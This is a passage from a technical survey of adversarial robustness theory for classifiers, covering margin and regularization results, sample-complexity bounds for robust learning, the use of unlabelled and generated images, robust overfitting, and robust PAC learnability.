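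Two years later Dekel and Shamir, in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, added the statistical theory. A longer version followed from Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*. They remark that earlier work on noisy training sets is entirely orthogonal to theirs. Their adversary waits until training is over, knows the inner workings of the classifier, and chooses separately for each test input which features to delete. If all features count equally and the adversary may delete up to $N$ of them, the error they define is

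$$R(w,b)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,y\Big(b+\sum_{j\in J}w_jx_j\Big)\le 0\ \text{ for some } J \text{ omitting at most } N \text{ features}\Big].$$

This is robust error as later theorists define it, for linear rules and with deletions as the perturbation set.

The generalization bound works much like the classical ones. Take $n$ features with values between $-1$ and $1$, no constant term $b$, and weights no larger than $C$. Write $P=n-N$ for the number of features that must survive, and choose a safety margin $\kappa$. Let $L_\kappa$ be the fraction of training examples whose score the adversary can push below $\kappa$ (the requirement rises slightly if the adversary deletes fewer features than allowed). Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, all such rules satisfy

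$$R(w)\le L_\kappa+\sqrt{\frac{2L_\kappa\,\beta}{m-1}}+\frac{2\beta}{m-1},\qquad \beta=\ln\frac{m}{\delta}+n\ln\max\Big\{\frac{4PC}{\kappa},1\Big\}.$$

The bound is low enough to be informative. Suppose there are 784 pixels, 60,000 training images and 95 percent confidence, and $C$ is $10\kappa/P$, ten times the smallest cap that permits such a margin. If the adversary could not push any training image below the margin, the bound would limit robust error to about 10 percent. A linear rule for digits would not meet that condition on its training set, but the calculation shows that distribution-free guarantees could cover an adversary at test time, as they did in 2008 for one who deletes features from the input of a linear rule.

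This analysis leads to the wrong defence against small changes to every pixel. Dekel and colleagues wanted classifiers to spread their weight over many features, so that no deletion would do much damage. They warned that if one feature equalled the correct label, common methods would put most of their weight on it. The coordinate $x_0$ in the earlier example is such a feature. The table gives the error, under three conditions, of a rule that uses only $x_0$ and of a rule that sums the other 10,000 coordinates.

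| Adversary | Rule that uses $x_0$ | Rule that sums the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.00003% |
| Deletes up to 20 coordinates | 100% | about 0.0006% |
| Moves each coordinate by up to 0.1 | 0% | 99.99997% |

An engineer who prepared for deletions would choose the summing rule, which an adversary with many tiny changes can fool almost every time.

### Regularized support vector machines

Support vector machines, the leading classifiers of the early 2000s, seemed to be robust by design. A soft-margin support vector machine assigns each example a hinge loss, $\max[1-y(w\cdot x+b),0]$. This loss is zero if the example is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, and it grows linearly as the example moves toward the wrong side. Training also adds a penalty on the length of $w$, a form of regularization, which discourages complicated classifiers.

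Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to protection against an adversary. If no linear rule classifies the whole training set correctly, then the problem

$$\min_{w,b}\;\max_{\|u_1\|_2+\dots+\|u_m\|_2\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big[1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i+u_i)+b),\,0\big]$$

has the same solutions as

$$\min_{w,b}\;c\,\|w\|_2+\sum_{i=1}^m\max\big[1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),\,0\big].$$

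The first is a robust optimization problem, in which the designer picks the best option assuming an adversary will then do the worst. The second is the regularized support vector machine. (The usual version squares $\|w\|_2$, which amounts to a different choice of $c$.) The two problems are equivalent. Moving an example by $u_i$ raises its loss by at most $\|w\|_2\|u_i\|_2$, so all the moves together add at most $c\|w\|_2$. The adversary can reach this maximum by moving one example that the rule already misclassifies by the full distance $c$. Such an example always exists because no rule classifies every example correctly.

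The theorem guarantees much less robustness than it appears to, because the budget $c$ covers the entire training set. On MNIST, a budget just large enough to move one image by 1.6, the average length of the changes that fooled the smaller of Szegedy's networks, comes to less than 0.00003 per image when shared equally among 60,000 images. The adversary of 2013 could move every image by the full 1.6.

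Xu and colleagues knew that earlier work on robust classification had limited each example's movement separately, as adversarial training does now, but they rejected this approach as overly conservative. If each of the $m$ examples can move by $c$, the total movement can reach $mc$, and the penalty on $w$ may have to be $m$ times as large as when the total is limited to $c$. This is too pessimistic for random noise, which rarely pushes every example in the most damaging direction.

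In "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines" (2009), Xu, Caramanis and Mannor mainly wanted to explain why support vector machines do well on ordinary test data. When the training set is large, most test examples are close to a training example with the same label, so one can treat the test set as a slightly shifted copy of the training set. A rule that tolerates small shifts will then have low error on the test set. They used this argument to prove, without the VC dimension, that support vector machines approach the best possible result as the data grow. They mentioned, as one motive for robust training, that a vision system should give a consistent answer if an image changes slightly, but they did not ask whether existing vision systems did so.

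### What a large margin guarantees

The margin of a linear rule is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. The $\ell_2$ distance from an input $x$ to the boundary is $|w\cdot x+b|/\|w\|_2$. If a correctly classified example lies 0.5 from the boundary, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter its predicted label. A large margin therefore guarantees that a linear rule is robust around its training examples. Theorists had been recommending large margins for years.

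The guarantee depends on how one measures distance. In $\ell_\infty$ distance the boundary lies $|w\cdot x+b|/\sum_i|w_i|$ away, which can be far less. Compare the same two rules again:

| | Typical $\ell_2$ distance to boundary | Typical $\ell_\infty$ distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that uses $x_0$ | 1 | 1 |
| Rule that sums the rest | 5 | 0.05 |

The summing rule is the safer of the two by $\ell_2$ distance. Even the closest of 1,000 training examples would usually lie more than 1 from its boundary, so a learner choosing between these rules by $\ell_2$ margin would usually pick the summing rule, even though it fails when every coordinate moves by 0.1.

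Nonlinear classifiers are also harder to analyze because their margins are not distances between inputs. A kernel support vector machine maps each input into another space, often one with far more dimensions, and separates the classes there. Xu and colleagues showed that if the mapping keeps nearby inputs close together, robustness in the new space carries over to the original inputs, to a degree that depends on the mapping. In a neural network, the natural margin is the gap between the score of the correct label and the next highest score. Converting this gap into a distance between images requires dividing it by the network's Lipschitz constant. With the bound of 792,792 for AlexNet, a gap of 10 would not rule out the possibility that the smallest change to a digital image could alter its label.

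### Two accounts of the years before 2013

Biggio and Roli argue in *Wild Patterns* that the study of attacks on machine learning was well established before 2014, and they object to papers that date it from the attacks on deep networks. They credit Dalvi and colleagues, and Lowd and Meek, with the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers, and they point to a 2007 workshop on the subject at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In their view, researchers who entered the field after 2014 rediscovered much that security specialists already knew.

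Goodfellow says most machine learning researchers had ignored the problem because, until about 2013, classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that mistakes on altered ones were not interesting. Once programs began to match people on standard image tests, it seemed strange that a slight change could make a program fail.

The two accounts are compatible, since one is about whether the field existed and the other is about who took an interest. The history of spam filtering supports Goodfellow's explanation. The filter that Dalvi and colleagues attacked wrongly blocked only 2 of 2,412 legitimate messages, so it worked well enough for its failures under attack to stand out, and spammers could profit from those failures. Digit recognition fits the explanation less well, because neural networks were misreading only about 1 percent of MNIST digits by the late 1990s, yet for some fifteen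 years hardly anyone checked how small a change would make them fail.

The strongest evidence that nobody foresaw the failure comes from Biggio and Roli's own history. Many security researchers had concluded from the attacks on linear filters that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked a nonlinear support vector machine that detected malicious PDF files, and the most aggressive attack they could think of succeeded with only 0.025 percent of the files. They suspected that the classifier's complex transformation of its inputs was too hard for an attacker to invert. Biggio's group responded by following the gradient, which required no inversion, and soon evaded classifiers of this kind. Szegedy's group was also surprised. According to Biggio and Roli, they had been studying what in a picture determines a network's answer, and expected that changing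 the answer would require visible changes to the object or its background.

Biggio and Roli are right about when the field began and about much of its method. Their case for priority is weaker on the finding that made adversarial examples famous, which is that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify an image. Adding twenty words to a spam message leaves it readable, but the recipient can see the added words.

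### What a calculation in 2008 could have shown

For linear classifiers, the necessary mathematics already existed. The formula for $\ell_\infty$ distance needs only the weights, and the theorem of Xu and colleagues holds for any norm, with a matching penalty on $w$. Anyone with a linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s could have worked out that a modest shift in every pixel would make it misclassify nearly every image, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy demonstrated in 2014. Probably nobody did because the question had no obvious use. Spam researchers counted words, and researchers in robust optimization were mostly protecting against noise and missing measurements, which seldom push every coordinate the wrong way at once.

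No theorem would have shown that neural networks fail this way. A large upper limit, like the one for AlexNet, does not prove that a network fails. Proving that a trained network has an adversarial example near almost every photograph would have required knowing what kind of function training produces on photographs, and nobody could derive that. The linear case might have suggested a conjecture, but specialists who knew that case well had guessed the opposite.

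The conjecture would have been easy to test. An attack on a network needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which backpropagation computes with almost no extra work. Engineers had used backpropagation to train networks since the 1980s, so researchers could have attacked a digit classifier this way more than a decade before Szegedy's group did.

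## Does robustness need more training data?

Once researchers could produce adversarial examples cheaply, they could also train networks on them, and by 2018 adversarial training gave networks that were robust on their own training images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained one on CIFAR-10 until it classified nearly all the training images correctly under attack. On the test images its robust accuracy, the share it classified correctly under attack, was 47 percent, about 50 points lower. It got 87 percent of the unaltered test images right, so in the ordinary sense it had generalized well. (Because attacks can miss adversarial examples, such figures are upper limits.)

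The robust generalization gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. On MNIST the gap was small, and robust accuracy on the test images was about 90 percent. On CIFAR-10, training had produced a network that resisted the attack on the training images, so the network was large enough and the optimizer good enough. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that there were too few training images.

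### One example or fourteen

They examined the idea in a model simple enough for them to count the examples. An input has $n$ coordinates, its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z.$$

Here $z$ is standard normal noise, independent in each coordinate, and $\theta$ is a vector of length $\sqrt n$ that the learner does not know. The inputs form two Gaussian clouds, centred at $\theta$ and $-\theta$. A typical coordinate of $\theta$ has size about 1, while the noise level $\sigma$ is a constant $c$ times $n^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal.

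A natural learner flips the sign of the negative examples, averages all $m$ of them, and labels new inputs with the sign of $w\cdot x$, where

$$w=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m y_i x_i .$$

Each coordinate of $w$ equals that of $\theta$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt m$. This makes $w\cdot\theta$ about $n$ and the squared length of $w$ about $n(1+\sigma^2/m)$, so the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\theta$ is about

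$$\rho=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/m}} .$$

On a fresh example, the score $y(w\cdot x)$ is normally distributed with a mean $\rho\sqrt n/\sigma$ standard deviations above zero, and the rule errs when the score is negative. With a single training example, $\rho$ is roughly $1/\sigma$, so the mean is about $\sqrt n/\sigma^2 = 1/c^2$ standard deviations above zero, whatever the dimension. One example therefore gives a low standard error if $c$ is small enough. The learned direction is a poor estimate of $\theta$, almost at right angles to it, but with thousands of coordinates its small component along $\theta$ is enough.

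As with any linear rule, an adversary who may move each coordinate by $r$ can lower the score by $r\sum_i|w_i|$, which is at most $r\sqrt n\,\|w\|_2$. Measured in standard deviations, the mean is then still at least

$$\frac{\sqrt n}{\sigma}\,(\rho-r).$$

The rule is safe once $\rho$ is well above $r$. This requires $m$ to exceed $\sigma^2r^2/(1-r^2)$. Because $\sigma^2 = c^2\sqrt n$, the number of examples needed is of order $r^2\sqrt n$.

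A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $n$ is 3,072. Suppose that $\sigma$ is 5, $r$ is 0.5 (a tenth of the noise), and the coordinates of $\theta$ come from a standard normal distribution, which makes $\sum_i|w_i|$ about $0.8\sqrt n\,\|w\|_2$. The adversary can cancel any coordinate whose estimated signal is below $r$, so a rule that ignores those coordinates does better than the averaging rule. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate a formula for the best robust rule for separating two Gaussian clouds. The last column comes from applying that formula to what a learner can infer about $\theta$ from its examples.

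| Training examples | Standard error, averaging rule | Robust error, averaging rule | Lowest robust error for any learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 99% | 46% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 92% | 34% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 46% | 9% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

With one example, even the best learner does little better than a rule that ignores the input and always outputs $+1$, which has a robust error of 50 percent. The averaging rule needs about 14 examples to bring its robust error down to 1.5 percent, and the best learner needs about 9. A learner given $\theta$ would almost never fail, so these errors come from having too few examples. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many coordinates. With the noise scaled to match, one example still gives a standard error below 1.5 percent, but the averaging rule needs about 50 to reach a robust error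 of 1.5 percent.

### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Schmidt and colleagues proved that the cost grows in this way for every learning algorithm, however much computation it uses. They draw $\theta$ from a standard normal distribution and consider what someone who has only the $m$ examples can know about the next one. To that person, a new positive example comes from a Gaussian cloud centred at

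$$\mu=\frac{m}{\sigma^2+m}\,w,$$

and a new negative example comes from an identical cloud centred at $-\mu$. If no coordinate of $\mu$ is larger than $r$, the adversary can subtract $\mu$ from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both clouds then have their centre at zero and no classifier can tell them apart.

The coordinates of $\mu$ have standard deviation $\rho$, and the largest of the $n$ coordinates is usually about $\rho\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The adversary can therefore cancel the whole signal until $m$ reaches roughly $r^2\sigma^2/(2\ln n)$. The formal statement, which has a worse constant, is that the expected robust error is at least $\tfrac12(1-1/n)$ if $m\le r^2\sigma^2/(8\ln n)$. Apart from the logarithm, this bound on $m$ grows at the same rate as the number of examples the averaging rule needs.

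With the settings in the table, the formal bound is a tenth of an example for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, so it guarantees nothing at that size. It first exceeds one example at close to a million coordinates. The theorem describes how the amount of data needed grows with dimension, and numbers for a particular size require a separate calculation, as in the table.

The proof also shows a simple case of transfer, since subtracting the same $\mu$ fools every classifier that learned from those examples. It does not explain why adversarial examples transferred between those of Szegedy's networks that shared no training images, because $\mu$ depends on the training sample.

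### Digits in black and white

Schmidt and colleagues found a different explanation for the small gap on MNIST in a second model. Each coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ and agrees with $y\theta_i$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$, where $\tau$ is of order $n^{-1/4}$. One example is again enough for a low standard error. Linear rules again need a number of examples that grows almost as fast as $\sqrt n$ to resist changes comparable to $\tau$. Every linear rule has a robust error of at least one sixth against changes larger than $3\tau$.

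A nonlinear step removes the need for extra training data. Before classifying an input, the learner replaces each coordinate by $+1$ if it is zero or more and by $-1$ otherwise. This removes any change smaller than 1 per coordinate, so one training example is enough for a robust error of at most 1 percent. Rounding does not help in the Gaussian model, because it would erase the small differences between values that carry the signal.

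MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or blank paper, so under the second model, rounding should help there. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a small network with a fixed layer that applies two thresholds to each pixel. The network then needed far fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. Even with ordinary training, it came close to the best robustness known at the time against changes of 0.1 per pixel. On CIFAR-10, where intermediate shades matter, the thresholds made no significant difference. Researchers had tested many early defences mainly on MNIST, and this result suggests that some of those defences' success came from the dataset.

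### Examples without labels

Paying people to label photographs costs much more than collecting them. In the Gaussian model, the averaging rule uses a label only to decide whether to flip an example's sign, and a classifier that misclassifies 1.5 percent of unperturbed examples can make that decision almost as well as a person. After one labelled example, about 15 unlabelled ones are as useful as the 14 labelled ones.

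Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a general version in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They set the noise so that $m_0$ labelled examples give a standard error of at most one third. In a procedure called self-training, the learner averages these examples, uses the result to label a larger unlabelled set, and averages that set to get its final rule. Even if a third of the new labels are wrong, the correct ones outnumber them, so the average still points along $\theta$. It is shorter, but its length doesn't affect a linear rule. As the set grows, the noise averages out. The proof requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the number of labelled ones that would suffice, but the two numbers grow at the same rate.

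To try this on photographs, Carmon and colleagues used the collection of 80 million small images that CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Most of these show none of the ten categories, so they trained a network to recognize relevant ones and kept 50,000 per category, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image. An ordinary network labelled these 500,000 images. They then trained another network on these and CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes the network when its output changes under attack. The table gives accuracies on the test set, where attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 grey levels.

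| Training method | Images | Accuracy, unaltered | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 50,000 labelled | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| TRADES | the same and 500,000 self-labelled | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary | the same and 500,000 self-labelled | 96.4% | 0% |

As with the linear rules earlier, more data did not improve robustness when the training method was not designed to improve it. The gain from robust training extended to certified robustness, where a proof shows that no change within a stated distance can alter the answer. For changes of up to 2 grey levels, the share of test images with a correct and certified answer rose from 58.6 to 63.8 percent.

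The SVHN dataset of photographed house numbers allowed a cleaner comparison. It has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 extra ones, all labelled. With the core set alone, robust accuracy against changes of up to 4 grey levels was 75.3 percent. Adding the extra images raised it to 86.0 percent without their labels and 86.4 percent with them. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the images rather than their labels, which is consistent with the model.

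Other groups reached similar conclusions within weeks. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that unlabelled CIFAR-10 images gave over 95 percent of the improvement from the same number of labelled ones. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) contains a separate proof for the Gaussian model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) reports that easily generated images from outside the original collection also substantially raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But Carmon and colleagues showed that if only a fraction $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples carry any signal, self-training in the Gaussian model needs $1/\alpha$ times as many relevant ones.

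### Robust overfitting

Part of the gap on CIFAR-10 came simply from training for too long. In ordinary training, engineers usually train a network for as long as is practical, because its test error keeps falling or at least does not rise much. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training the robust test error eventually rises. On CIFAR-10 it fell to 43.2 percent shortly after the optimizer first reduced its step size, then climbed to 51.4 percent by the end of training, while the robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

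| Images | Largest change, in grey levels | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The remedy is to set aside some training images, measure robust error on them during training, and keep the version of the network with the lowest error. With this change, plain adversarial training matched most of the improvements that had been reported over it. On CIFAR-10, it reached a robust error of 42.3 percent, compared with the published 43.4 percent for TRADES with the same network design and the same attack.

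Rice and colleagues also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller network, including penalizing large weights, masking parts of images, and blending pairs of images. None clearly improved on the 46.7 percent robust error that early stopping gave. Combining early stopping with the 500,000 self-labelled images from Carmon and colleagues lowered it to 40.2 percent, which fits the idea that the network lacks data. But the Gaussian model does not cover the rise in error during training, because its averaging rule computes its answer in one step and so cannot be trained for too long.

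Larger networks still overfitted, although their best robust error was lower. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that large networks can fit their training data robustly and still have a low robust error on new data, if the classes are well separated and the data are of good quality. They constructed these networks by hand, so the proof does not show whether training would find one.

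### Generated images

Most recent work gets its extra images from diffusion models, networks that learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. All the leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, use generated images, according to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025). The figures below come from *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) and are for changes of up to 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the two numbers after it give the network's depth and relative width.

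| Generated images | Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 67.3% |
| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 70.7% |

This success is hard to reconcile with the theory that prompted it. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10, so its output can contain no information about the ten categories beyond what was in the original training images and the model's design. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues covers every algorithm, including one that trains on the output of a generator fitted to its examples. If the original images had been too few to support a robust accuracy above 55 percent, generated ones could not have raised it to 70. Much of the shortfall must therefore have come from how the networks learned. Schmidt and colleagues had noted that an algorithm with built-in assumptions suited to photographs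 could manage with fewer examples than the bound requires.

Nobody has fully explained why generated images help. Earlier researchers credited the images' realism. Huang, Chen and Lin doubt that this is the main reason, and mention evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones. They also raised a classifier's robust accuracy from 55.3 to 57.7 percent using only the original images, by training it to match the diffusion model's internal activations as well as to resist attacks.

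More training images will not make networks fully robust. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks on as many as 300 million generated images, reached 74 percent robust accuracy, and fitted curves to predict what larger runs would achieve. They estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent even with unlimited images of perfect quality, and that reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. In a small trial, people also scored about 90 percent on the altered images, because some attacks had changed the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted.

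### From Gaussian clouds to photographs

Several of the Gaussian model's qualitative predictions were correct. On SVHN, standard accuracy levelled off at far fewer images than robust accuracy did, and unlabelled images were nearly as useful as labelled ones. Carmon and colleagues say they ran their experiments because of what they had noticed in the model.

The theoretical model's numbers do not carry over to photographs. In the first table, robust error under the averaging rule falls from 92 to 7 percent when the number of examples grows fivefold. The model has only one signal direction to learn, and robust error drops sharply once the learner knows it well enough. No comparable drop has appeared on photographs. On CIFAR-10, going from 1 million to 20 million generated images raised robust accuracy by about 3 points, with the same network design and three times as many passes of training.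 Schmidt and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows what value of $\sigma$ would describe real images, and that a smaller one would make robust learning easier.

Dan and colleagues objected that the original analysis covers a narrow range of settings, with low noise and limits on the adversary that suit the proof. They derived the best possible rates for Gaussian clouds of any shape and showed that the amount of data needed depends on where the signal lies, much as it did for the summing rule and the rule that uses $x_0$. An adversary can cancel a signal spread evenly over all coordinates, and then no amount of data helps, but the same attack cannot cancel an equally strong signal in a single coordinate.

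More training examples can widen the difference in standard error between a robustly trained classifier and an ordinary one before they begin to narrow it. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved this for both of Schmidt's models in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*.

Gaussian clouds also overlap, whereas photographs of different things are usually far apart. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) therefore studies linear rules on data that some linear rule classifies with no robust errors. If the classes are only just far enough apart for the adversary's radius, then for every learner there is a distribution on which its robust error is at least of order $n/m$, although a standard method gets its standard error down to order $1/m$. If the classes are further apart than that by a fixed margin, the robust error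 can also fall as $1/m$, regardless of the dimension $n$. The amount of extra data robustness requires thus depends on how far the separation between classes exceeds the minimum needed for the adversary's radius. Distribution-free bounds cannot reflect this difference, because the VC dimension of linear rules is $n+1$ with or without an adversary.

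## Can everything that is learnable be learned robustly?

Schmidt and colleagues measured how many extra examples robustness requires on one family of distributions. PAC learning requires a number of examples that is sufficient for every distribution, and for standard error such a number exists whenever the VC dimension is finite. Between 2018 and 2026, theorists worked out what happens when robust error replaces standard error. Every class of two-label classifiers that is learnable in the ordinary sense is also robustly learnable, from about as many examples in the worst case. But the learner may have to output a classifier from outside the class, and finding it may take far too much computation.

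### Bounds that carried over

Robust PAC learning keeps the earlier definitions, including the agnostic one, but replaces standard error with robust error. The learner is given the perturbation set $P(x)$ of every input and trains on unaltered examples. A distribution is realizable in this setting if some member of the class $H$ has zero robust error on it. If every $P(x)$ contains only $x$, robust PAC learning reduces to ordinary PAC learning.

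Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, adapted the classical proof by counting patterns of robust errors instead of patterns of labels. Their adversarial VC dimension, $d_P$, is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the class can produce every possible pattern of robust errors. Robust empirical risk minimization then succeeds in the agnostic setting with at most

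$$C\,\frac{d_P\ln(d_P/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, where $C$ is a fixed constant.

For linear rules on $n$ coordinates and any of the usual distances, $d_P$ is $n+1$, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. One can scale the weights so that $y(w\cdot x+b)$ equals the distance from $x$ to the boundary, negative if $x$ is on the wrong side. An ordinary error then means this number is at most 0, and a robust error means it is at most $r$. Moving the threshold from 0 to $r$ does not let the class produce every pattern of errors on a larger set of examples.

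Other classes behave very differently. Cullina and colleagues considered points with whole-number coordinates and a class in which each classifier labels a single point positive and all others negative. Its VC dimension is 1, because no classifier in it labels two points positive. Suppose the adversary can move each coordinate by up to 1, and two points in the plane, $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, are negative examples. The classifier whose positive point is $(0,0)$ makes a robust error on both, since the adversary can move either example there. The classifier for $(0,1)$ fails only on the first example, the classifier for $(1,0)$ fails only on the second, and the classifier for $(1,1)$ fails on neither. With $k$ coordinates, the same idea gives $k$ examples and all $2^k$ patterns of robust error, so $d_P$ can be arbitrarily large while the VC dimension stays at 1.

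Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, used a different measure of a class, its Rademacher complexity, which is how closely its members can match random labels on the training inputs. For linear rules with a weight vector of length at most $W$, the ordinary complexity is at most $WB/\sqrt m$ if no input is longer than $B$. The number of coordinates does not appear, so a rule with small weights can have a good bound even in very high dimensions. Against an adversary who moves each coordinate by up to $r$, the upper limit becomes

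$$\frac{W\,(B+r\sqrt n)}{\sqrt m}.$$

The adversary has the same effect on this limit as making every input longer by $r\sqrt n$, the $\ell_2$ length of the largest allowed change. Yin and colleagues also proved that the complexity is at least a constant fraction of $Wr\sqrt{n/m}$, so a better analysis can't remove the dependence on $n$. Limiting the sum of the absolute weights to $W$ removes it and reduces the extra term to $rW/\sqrt m$. In their experiments with linear rules trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, a penalty on that sum reduced the robust generalization gap, and the gap grew with the number of coordinates.

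The adversary thus raises one measure of linear rules and leaves the other, the VC dimension, unchanged. The VC dimension grows with the number of coordinates even without an adversary, whereas bounds based on the length of the weights depend on that number only when there is an adversary.

### A class that no proper learner can handle

Bounds of this kind justify robust empirical risk minimization. A learner that always outputs a member of $H$ is called proper. In ordinary learning, a proper learner suffices for every class of finite VC dimension. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 for which no proper learner achieves low robust error.

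As an example of their construction, take 300 inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The class contains one classifier for each way of choosing 100 of these inputs. That classifier outputs $-1$ at 100 weak spots, one inside the perturbation set of each chosen input, and $+1$ everywhere else. No two classifiers share a weak spot, and none of the 300 inputs is itself a weak spot.

This class cannot shatter two points. Shattering them would require a classifier that answers $-1$ at both, so both would have to be weak spots of the same classifier. Every other classifier would then answer $+1$ at both, so no classifier in the class would give the two points different labels, as shattering also requires.

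Suppose the data consist of 200 of the 300 inputs, all equally likely and all labelled $+1$. Every classifier in the class has zero standard error. One of them also has zero robust error, because its weak spots lie next to the 100 inputs that never occur. The learner receives 100 examples, so at least 100 of the inputs that occur are missing from its training set, and it cannot tell these from the 100 that never occur. Whichever classifier it outputs has weak spots next to 100 inputs. Even if the learner has seen none of those 100 inputs, on average at least half of them occur in the data. The expected robust error is therefore at least 50 out of 200, or 25 percent.

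The learner could solve this particular problem with more examples, but the construction works for any sample size $m$, using $3m$ inputs. Montasser and colleagues combined the versions for all sample sizes into one class. The classifiers built for one version answer $-1$ on the inputs of every other version and are useless there. The combined class still has VC dimension 1, but for every proper learner and every $m$, there is a realizable distribution on which the learner's robust error exceeds one eighth with probability at least one seventh.

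An improper learner can succeed on the 300 inputs by answering $+1$ everywhere. It can get this rule from a majority vote of any three classifiers in the class, because at most one classifier answers $-1$ at any given input.

### From exponential to linear

Montasser and colleagues proved that every class of finite VC dimension can be learned robustly by an improper learner, whatever the perturbation sets. (Finite VC dimension isn't necessary. If the adversary can replace any input with any other, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be robust, and one example is enough to choose the label, however rich the class.) Their learner runs the robust minimizer on many small subsets of the training data and combines the resulting classifiers into a vote by boosting, which adds classifiers one at a time and concentrates on the perturbed inputs that earlier ones got wrong. The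 final vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example. It can be reconstructed from a small part of the training set, so its success on the remaining examples is good evidence that it will succeed on new ones.

This proof requires on the order of $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d^*$ is the dual VC dimension, which reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. Each input divides the classifiers into those that label it positive and those that label it negative, and $d^*$ is the VC dimension of these divisions. It can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$. For a class of VC dimension 10, that is 2,047, so the bound could be about 2,000 times the ordinary requirement. Nobody knew whether robust learning needed that many examples or whether a better proof could lower the bound.

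It was wasteful. In August 2026 Montasser proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that order $d/\varepsilon$ examples are enough in the realizable setting for any fixed confidence. A few weeks later, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved the same result in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, along with a bound of order $d/\varepsilon^2$ in the agnostic setting. These are the same rates as in ordinary learning, and no bound that covers all perturbation sets can improve on them, because one of those sets lets the adversary change nothing.

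Both learners use bagging, a 1990s technique that trains a classifier on each of many random subsamples and takes a majority vote. A single robust minimizer may have a weak spot near a large share of new examples, as in the class above. Montasser explains that bagging helps because minimizers trained on different subsamples tend to have different weak spots, so any one altered input fools only a few of them. To defeat the vote, the adversary has to find an altered input that fools at least half of them.

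### Counting the failures

Suppose a class has VC dimension $d = 10$, and some member makes no robust errors on a training set of 60,000 examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave out one example, run the robust minimizer on every subset of the other 59,999, and check whether the adversary can fool the majority vote of the resulting classifiers on the example left out. They repeat this test for each example and give a short proof that at most $60d$ of the tests fail, which is 600 here, or 1 percent.

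To see why, suppose that 600 tests fail. For each failed test, pick one altered input that the vote misclassifies, and call it the witness for the left-out example. Consider all $2^{60{,}000}$ subsets of the full training set and the minimizer for each. For each of the 600 examples, half of the subsets omit it, and the minimizers for those subsets are the ones that voted in its test. At least half of those minimizers misclassified the witness, so each witness is misclassified by at least a quarter of all the minimizers. On average, a minimizer therefore misclassifies at least 150 of the 600 witnesses.

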